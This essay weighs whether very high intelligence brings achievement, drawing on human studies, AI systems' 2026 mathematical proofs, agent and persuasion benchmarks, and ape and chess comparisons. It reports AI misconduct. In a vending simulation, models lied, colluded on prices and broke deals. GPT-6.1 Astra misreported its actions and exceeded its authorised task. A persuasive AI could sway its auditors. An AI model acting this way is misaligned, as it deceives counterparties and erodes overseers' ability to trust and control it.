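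About 23,000 people in a million have an IQ of 130 or more, so by Gignac's estimate only about one in 270 of them is equally exceptional in the other two traits. This helps explain why most very intelligent people have ordinary careers, but it does not show that anyone needs all three traits at that level. An employer who looked for a high total across the three traits would find many more suitable people, since a very high score on one could offset a moderate score on another.

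The estimate also depends on which traits go on the list and how researchers measure them. In *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits*, Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of .41 between cognitive ability and a general personality factor in Finnish army data, close to the Swedish figure of .39. The Swedish interviewers knew the test scores, which explains some of the Swedish correlation, but the Finnish questionnaire had no interviewer. With a correlation of .39, about one in eight people at least 2 SD above the mean in intelligence would also be at least 2 SD above the mean in non-cognitive ability, compared with one in 44 if the two were unrelated.

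### What able people want

Many able people do not seek power or wealth, as the SMPY participants' answers about work and family showed. Shockley's model suggests that this matters a great deal, because the factors behind achievement multiply. Someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 has 50 per cent more of one factor, and someone who never stands for office cannot win, however able they are.

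Lack of motivation explains why particular people with very high IQs hold no important position. It explains why very able people are scarce in such positions only if they want them less often than other people do. If one person in ten sought high office at every level of ability, the most able people would keep their full advantage.

There is little sign that intelligent men are less ambitious in general. The Finnish questionnaire includes leadership motivation and achievement striving, and men with higher cognitive ability tended to score higher on its traits overall. The very ablest may differ because they have more interesting alternatives, such as research, but the difference in ambition would have to be huge to cancel their advantage. If people with an IQ of 145 were half as likely to try as average people, their advantage in reaching the top 1 per cent under the normal model would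 fall from twentyfold to tenfold.

### Family resources and luck

Family circumstances help form the traits that accompany intelligence. Jokela and colleagues found that Finnish men scored higher on economically useful personality traits if their parents were richer or better educated, and lower if they had many siblings. Average scores on most of these traits were 0.2 to 0.6 SD higher among men born in 1976 than among men born in 1962. Changes in family background, mainly better-educated parents, could account for about a third of the overall rise. The study can't show that parents' schooling caused that part of the rise, but an able child from a poor family is probably more likely to lack some of these traits, as well as money and connections.

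According to Gensowski, 38 per cent of her sample of Terman's men described their families' finances in childhood as limited, and only 4 per cent as abundant. Because she compared men with similar family circumstances, differences in family wealth are unlikely to explain the gains she found from personality.

Luck is harder to measure. Lindqvist and Vestman's fullest calculation included both ability scores, corrected for measurement error, along with education, experience, region and family background. Together these accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in wages. The other 63 per cent includes luck, but also traits that nobody measured and choices such as preferring an interesting job to a well-paid one.

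If luck multiplies the other factors, it makes the largest difference to the most able people. In the time an average scientist takes to write one paper, a scientist who is 50 per cent better at all eight of Shockley's abilities would write about 26. A lucky break that doubles output would give the first scientist one extra paper and the second about 26. The same difference in luck can therefore leave two equally gifted people near the top of a field much further apart than two equally ordinary people.

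## What AI systems with very high test scores have achieved so far

AI systems provide a separate test of whether high scores bring results, because their scores have risen so fast that we can look for results within months. Results have followed quickly in mathematics, but the gains in software, research and business are smaller so far, and it is harder to tell what is limiting them.

### From test questions to open problems

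FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The hardest problems are in a group called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a record 38 per cent of Tier 4. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that followed in September 2026, OpenAI claimed a score of 98 per cent, or 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version of the set.

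OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and when Epoch tested GPT-5.4, the company had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. This does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of those problems and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had held back. This access can't explain Astra's score either, unless OpenAI later gained access to more of the problems, because Astra failed on only one of the 43 problems and at least 15 of them would have been new to the company.

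Epoch then tried Astra on problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them online, chose 68 unsolved ones he considered difficult and important. Epoch gave each of five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, while two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none.

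The same model scored 98 per cent on very hard questions with known answers and 3 per cent on important open ones. Some of the difference comes from the requirement to write proofs in Lean, which can be far more work than finding them. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

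The small budget may also have held Astra back. Epoch made further attempts with more money and varied set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. It solved two of them on every attempt and the others on only a third or half of its attempts. Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because most attempts failed. A further 172 attempts on the remaining problems solved none of them. Epoch concluded that AI breakthroughs of this kind were real but still fairly uncommon.

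Solutions became more common within weeks. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes all solutions, whether by humans or AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company was embarrassed when Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about.

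In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as three hours of its most expensive public chatbot. OpenAI published about one group of results for every eleven problems, but this isn't a success rate because it published only the results it judged significant. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

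About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Among the rest, a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript on which two others depended, so OpenAI withdrew all three within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. An independent group of mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

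Sutherland told reporters that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Other mathematicians disagreed about the quality of the writing. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University as calling some of the texts AI slop and saying he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the texts he had looked at cited other people's work better than Bauerschmidt's description suggests. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era in mathematics.

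### What a machine check establishes

A Lean check can show that a proof has no logical gaps, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, shows how this can go wrong. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved it in about 88 hours and then spent 17 hours formalising and checking the proof.

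A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two proofs.

The model's share of the work is also unclear. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied the allegations.

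In October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of a second million-dollar problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it, so other mathematicians cannot yet judge the claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis and after

The strongest result so far came from Anthropic, where Alpöge works. On 20 November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published about 17 million lines of Lean.

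The volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people ran the code successfully, and that two independent tools confirmed it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland also checked the proof himself and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

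A bug in Lean, the software that checks these proofs, could in principle let a false proof through. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that past bugs had allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. He thought a determined AI could exploit such flaws, but saw no sign of this in the Riemann Hypothesis proof. He added that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, whereas several results without one had failed.

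Alpöge's part in the work makes it hard to say how much Claude did alone. In his announcement he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was describing his employer's product when the company was about to list on the stock market, which is a reason for caution about his account of how they found the proof, though not about the proof itself, which anyone can check.

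Three days later Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different, which computer scientists had been trying to show since 1979. Roughly, it means that some calculations that are easy to define have no efficient method using only addition and multiplication. OpenAI published its own proof the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, judged that the two proofs used similar techniques. Each company's contribution was therefore smaller than the fame of the problem suggests, since the world would have had a proof that day without it.

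The table shows how far people and machines had checked the main claims by late November 2026.

| Claim | Company | Machine check in Lean | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | Passed | Code and paper do not match |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | About 42% of main results | Most of the others lack a full independent check |
| Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | None published | Proof is private |
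| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Passed several independent checkers | Mathematicians have yet to absorb the argument |
| VP and VNP differ | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic's passed three independent checkers | No full human review on record |
| Limit on matrix multiplication | OpenAI | Narrower version only | No independent expert check announced |

The last row concerns the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which takes up much of the computing in modern AI. Doubling the width of the grids makes the textbook method take eight times as long. OpenAI claims that the best possible method would take only about 4.8 times as long (an exponent of exactly 2.25). *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the Czech site Root.cz, suggests that faster methods could reduce the cost of training AI. A Russian report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический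 предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), says that the new work will not speed up any real computation. The Russian report is probably right for now, because methods of this kind have usually been faster only for grids too large to occur in practice.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results either. He expects uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas, but he thinks understanding the Riemann proof will probably take years. The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it will consider paying the prize.

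Researchers outside the AI companies have also made progress with these systems. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for a standard problem, open for decades, of connecting points in a network while keeping the total weight of the links as small as possible. They wrote that a version of Astra generated the main ideas and that they checked and simplified them.

These results are strong evidence that better mathematical reasoning still brings more achievement at levels where few or no people can compete. They do not show how much each improvement in reasoning added, because the companies also spent heavily and tried thousands of problems.

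### Software, research and business

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases, the finished versions made available to users, rose by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Slow steps elsewhere in the work could produce that gap without any weakness in the AI. Suppose coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, programmers will finish 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the increase in the study. Even instant coding would raise the figure only to about 1.6.

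In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. In September it judged that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But it found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to rate how much Claude led, so the 26 per cent may be too high. It has less reason to understate the effect on its pace, although it might want to reassure people who fear that AI is already speeding up its own development.

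AI agents have done worse at open-ended research, where no automatic check can settle how good the work is. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two cases are very few, and the judges were well informed but not disinterested, since they had worked on the same questions. Both models were also weaker than those that produced the autumn's mathematical results.

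The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and would benefit from reporting a rise, which makes the flat figure more believable. But the figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose gain rose from 1 per cent of profit to 10 per cent would be counted the same way in both years.

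### Rival explanations for the gap

The business figures come from weaker AI systems than the mathematical ones do. McKinsey published its survey in August, before Astra's release, and most of the October manuscripts came from a model that no customer could buy. This timing supports people who think firms only need more time to reorganise their work around AI. But slow adoption is a poor explanation for Anthropic, whose staff use its models for most of their coding and which still found no sustained doubling of its pace.

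Others argue that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. Test questions are clearly stated and have definite answers, and AI companies compete to score well on them. Astra's results on the Erdős problems and the rejected research papers fit this view. The later mathematical results count against the strongest form of this view, because a model that had merely learned to pass tests could not have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But in mathematics, as in the tests, a computer can often check the answer, so a system can try repeatedly and keep only what works.

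The third possibility is that intelligence improves results less in most work than in mathematics, because results also depend on customers, slow experiments and other people's decisions, as they do in some human careers. The best evidence is the software figures, which show that downloads lagged behind releases, perhaps because better code does not make people want more programs.

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If adoption is the problem, companies should gain more as they learn to use the models they already have. If the tests are misleading, new models should keep setting records while still failing at open-ended research. If other steps set the limit, even organisations that use the best models for everything should speed up only modestly until they change those steps too. Anthropic comes closest to that last case, but the share of its work that Claude leads rose sharply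 within six months, so its record is still short.

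## Whether AI systems would supply the missing traits and resources

The steps that slow clever people down often require something other than reasoning, such as persistence, social skill, sound judgement or other people's trust. An AI system that lacked these would face the same limits however well it reasoned. Researchers have measured AI systems on several of these traits and resources, with very uneven results.

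### Persistence

METR, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to work through a job in many steps) can finish alone. It has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has paid skilled people to do most of them and timed their work. It then runs each agent six times on every task and calculates how the success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

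According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon is much shorter when we require more reliable work. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but 27 minutes at 80 per cent (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). If we extend the same curve to 95 per cent, the horizon drops to about two minutes. Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80 per cent, so reliability has improved quickly too, although METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.

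The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Growth in the time horizon across that range therefore overstates AI's progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the more recent gains are probably real.

An agent can recover from mistakes by trying again, as a persistent person does. An agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step project without a mistake about 11 times in 100. If it can tell when a step has gone wrong and may try each step up to three times, it will succeed about 92 times in 100. But this works only if a new attempt has a fair chance of success. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about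 a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again would have helped.

Agents do less well on ordinary company work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring model training to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

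Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too much on METR's tests. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks using people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, probably because real work is messy.

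### Social skill

The best evidence on social skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports on almost 19,000 text conversations between members of the public and either an AI system or a human persuader. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political, let competitive debaters, including four world champions, choose the topics, and paid the debaters to prepare.

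| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and it mattered little whether the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

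The researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So AI already matches the best human persuaders in this setting when limited to their writing speed, and easily outperforms them without that limit.

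The effects were short-lived, though. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, mostly about policies on which changing their minds had no consequences for them. The social skills that raise people's earnings include leading a team or keeping a difficult client for years, and nobody has tested AI systems on those nearly as carefully.

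### Judgement over long tasks

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet, and the model had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy (Anthropic's *Project Vend*). It lost money, selling goods below cost and giving discounts (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*). Staff also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic reports that the model once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

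For the next phase, the companies used a newer model and put a second AI agent in charge as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways halved and the shop began to make money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The article also describes deep flaws in how the agents worked on their own. We cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the new arrangements. Human businesses also use managers and rules to make up for the weaknesses of individual staff, so AI systems may not each need good judgement.

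Andon Labs also built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them hostile, and each model's score is an average of five runs. In a competitive version from the summer of 2026, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

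Opus 5 earned its top score in the vending machine simulation partly by cheating. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements, including price-fixing deals that it secretly undercut. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had started this by persuading its rivals to accept a minimum price and then selling below it. In a real town, suppliers could refuse to deal with such a shop, and price-fixing would be illegal in most countries. The score shows that agents can now pursue a goal through a long series of decisions, but not how much of the success came from good business sense and how much from a willingness to break promises.

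METR has begun to test judgement directly, and published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good.

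Office work often has this problem. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that goals change during a project and that colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did the job well. The evidence that AI will soon supply a missing trait is therefore weakest for judgement. The improvement between the two phases of the shop is encouraging, but mistakes do little harm when an AI is learning to sell snacks from a fridge.

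### Trust

People also have to be willing to let a capable system act. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

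The model was better at complex tasks than its predecessor and less inclined to stop before finishing a job, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness" (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Persistence makes an agent useful but can also make it harder to trust, and in this case the public got no benefit from the model's extra ability.

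Customers also hesitate to rely on AI. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article written for the newsletter *Faster, Please!* after the Mythos result, argued that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. If that is right, the returns to a more intelligent system depend on how far people can check its work, and they could stay low long after the system can do the job. But OpenAI held the model back voluntarily, and a developer with lower standards could have released it. Distrust therefore limits what AI does only where developers, customers or governments act on it.

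### Copies, speed and shared knowledge

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, each with everything the developers taught the original. A brilliant scientist can work on only one problem at a time, and most of what she knows is lost when she dies. Human experts each have to learn for themselves. The 43 debaters who practised for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

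Copies can make up for unreliability. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, then 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, though somebody still has to recognise the successful one. Copies of one system also share its blind spots, so on the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, a thousand copies would probably have done no better than one. Some work also can't be divided among copies. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

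In a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that they put in about $2,500 worth of work for every 1 per cent they cut from the training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to do the same task. The best models were cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300, and the weakest made no real progress. METR calls the human figure very uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that spending on AI work reaches diminishing returns sooner than spending on people, at least in a contest where the easy improvements have already been made.

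The case for copies and speed looks stronger inside Anthropic. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, which on a simple reading means the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without it.

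This goes further than Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said it did not believe its models had sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. However, Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

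### What intelligence can close and what people must grant

Better reasoning alone could plausibly close some of these gaps. Agents already finish longer tasks with each new model, and a system that understood a business better would give away less of its stock. It could also work out some of what an organisation never writes down. METR notes that most real work depends on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the project. A very able newcomer picks these up quickly, but only if colleagues answer questions and the company gives them access to its files.

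AI systems also generally cannot own property, hold a professional licence or sign a contract in their own name, and scoring higher on tests does not change the law. They need people or machines to do physical work for them. For example, Anthropic provided the premises for its shop and Andon Labs handled the logistics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging services and other platforms check who their users are, and they expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves, so even a very persuasive system may be unable to reach its intended audience.

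These limits apply mainly to an AI system acting alone. One that works for a company can use the company's money, licences and buildings. The benefits of very high intelligence would then go largely to people who already have such resources. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could happen with persuasion, and that influence could also shift to the firms that build the systems. But they also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

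How much the need for human consent would limit an AI system is disputed, because the system may be able to persuade people to give it. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims could use the same skill on the people who audit it. The effects of persuasion fade, but this would be little protection in an audit, since the auditor has to be persuaded only on the day of the decision. Fading matters more for arrangements that people can end, such as a supply contract or a manager's authority over staff, because an AI system would have to keep their agreement for months or years.

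## Evidence from outside the human range: apes and game-playing machines

The human studies cannot show what happens far outside the human range, because everyone in them had a human brain and grew up among other people. Chimpanzees are well below that range in most kinds of reasoning, and chess programs are well above it at chess.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzees', but the difference in power between the two species is far larger. Chimpanzees' survival in the wild now depends mostly on what people decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made this gap part of his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that better minds bring very large returns.

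Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour a bigger one only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy. The brains of our ancestors kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that extra brain tissue became more valuable over time, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving too. He thinks better wiring explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

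Among living people, brain size correlates with general intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may account for some of the correlation. At 0.3, people whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average would have an average IQ of 109.

Yudkowsky concludes that making minds larger or faster is worth more than adding more minds, and that designing them better is worth most. In his view, no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the great change to come from cheap copies of human-level minds. Hanson replied that people can easily invent new theories about distant events and should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones. Yudkowsky offered his ranking informally and admitted to "considerable handwaving" about brain size.

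The comparison makes it hard to believe that extra intelligence is worth little in general. But it is a single case, and humans differ from chimpanzees in more than individual intelligence.

### Culture as a rival explanation

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual people are not especially good at working out how to survive. He describes European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers had the same kind of brain but didn't know what to eat there or how to prepare it. In his account, humans came to dominate because they copy one another so well that useful knowledge builds up over generations, until it exceeds anything one person could invent.

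History gives this account some support. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, and human brains did not grow in that time. Accumulated knowledge must therefore explain most of the difference in power between a band of foragers and an industrial country. But chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little, so accumulation seems to require a certain kind of mind.

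Yudkowsky recognised the problem in *New report*, his announcement of the paper. It lists a section on how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from greater individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge. If that ability explains most of the advantage, an AI system as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees might not gain nearly as much, because humans can already accumulate knowledge. If individual intelligence explains most of it, the next step up could be as dramatic as the last.

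Comparing apes with children too young to have learned much from their culture is one way to separate the explanations. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to more than 200 chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Some tests covered the physical world, and others covered social skills such as copying a solution or working out what somebody intends.

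Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* explains that if humans simply have more general intelligence because their brains are bigger, the children should have led by a similar margin on every test. Instead, they did about as well as the apes on the physical tests and much better on the social ones, as the cultural explanation predicts.

But the researchers chose children of that age because their physical skills were about level with those of chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). The tie on the physical tests therefore comes partly from the study's design, and older children would have won. The result shows that social skills develop early in humans, but it doesn't rule out a human advantage in other kinds of reasoning. The social tests may also have suited the children better than the apes, because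 the children had spent two and a half years among people and the experimenters were human.

Later work complicates both explanations. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019) reanalysed ape results from the same set of tests and found that several separate abilities described the results better than a single ability did. The same was true of two-year-olds on a standard intelligence test. There may therefore be no single scale for measuring how much more intelligent a human is than an ape.

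The two explanations also overlap, because learning from others may lead a species to evolve better individual brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* compares Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems.

Raising apes among people tests whether culture is enough without a human brain. Such apes have learned some signs and symbols, but none has come close to the abilities of a human adult. Henrich's explorers had human brains but lacked the right culture, and they failed too. A human brain and the right culture therefore both seem necessary, and we cannot tell from the ape comparison how much of humanity's power a better brain would have brought on its own.

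### How long machines took to pass the best humans

Since ordinary people and geniuses have very similar brains, we might expect a machine that reaches beginner level to overtake the champion soon after. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, checked how long this took in several tasks.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating every human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). But programs that name the object in a photograph took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

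The range of human skill is therefore wide in some tasks and narrow in others. Years are a rough measure of this width, since they also depend on how many people were working on the problem and how quickly computers were improving. After reaching the level of the champions, chess programs kept improving for at least another 11 years and Go programs for another three, up to the date of the studies.

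Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any human had reached by 2020. Expected scores depend only on the difference between two ratings. A player rated d points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. By this formula, a beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against a player rated 2882.

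In 1984 the best program on a Swedish rating list was rated 1631 and ran on a 4-megahertz processor. By 2005 the leading program had passed human level on a processor with 300 times the clock speed (*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*). If we put human level at 2851, Garry Kasparov's highest rating, the gain was about 58 points a year.

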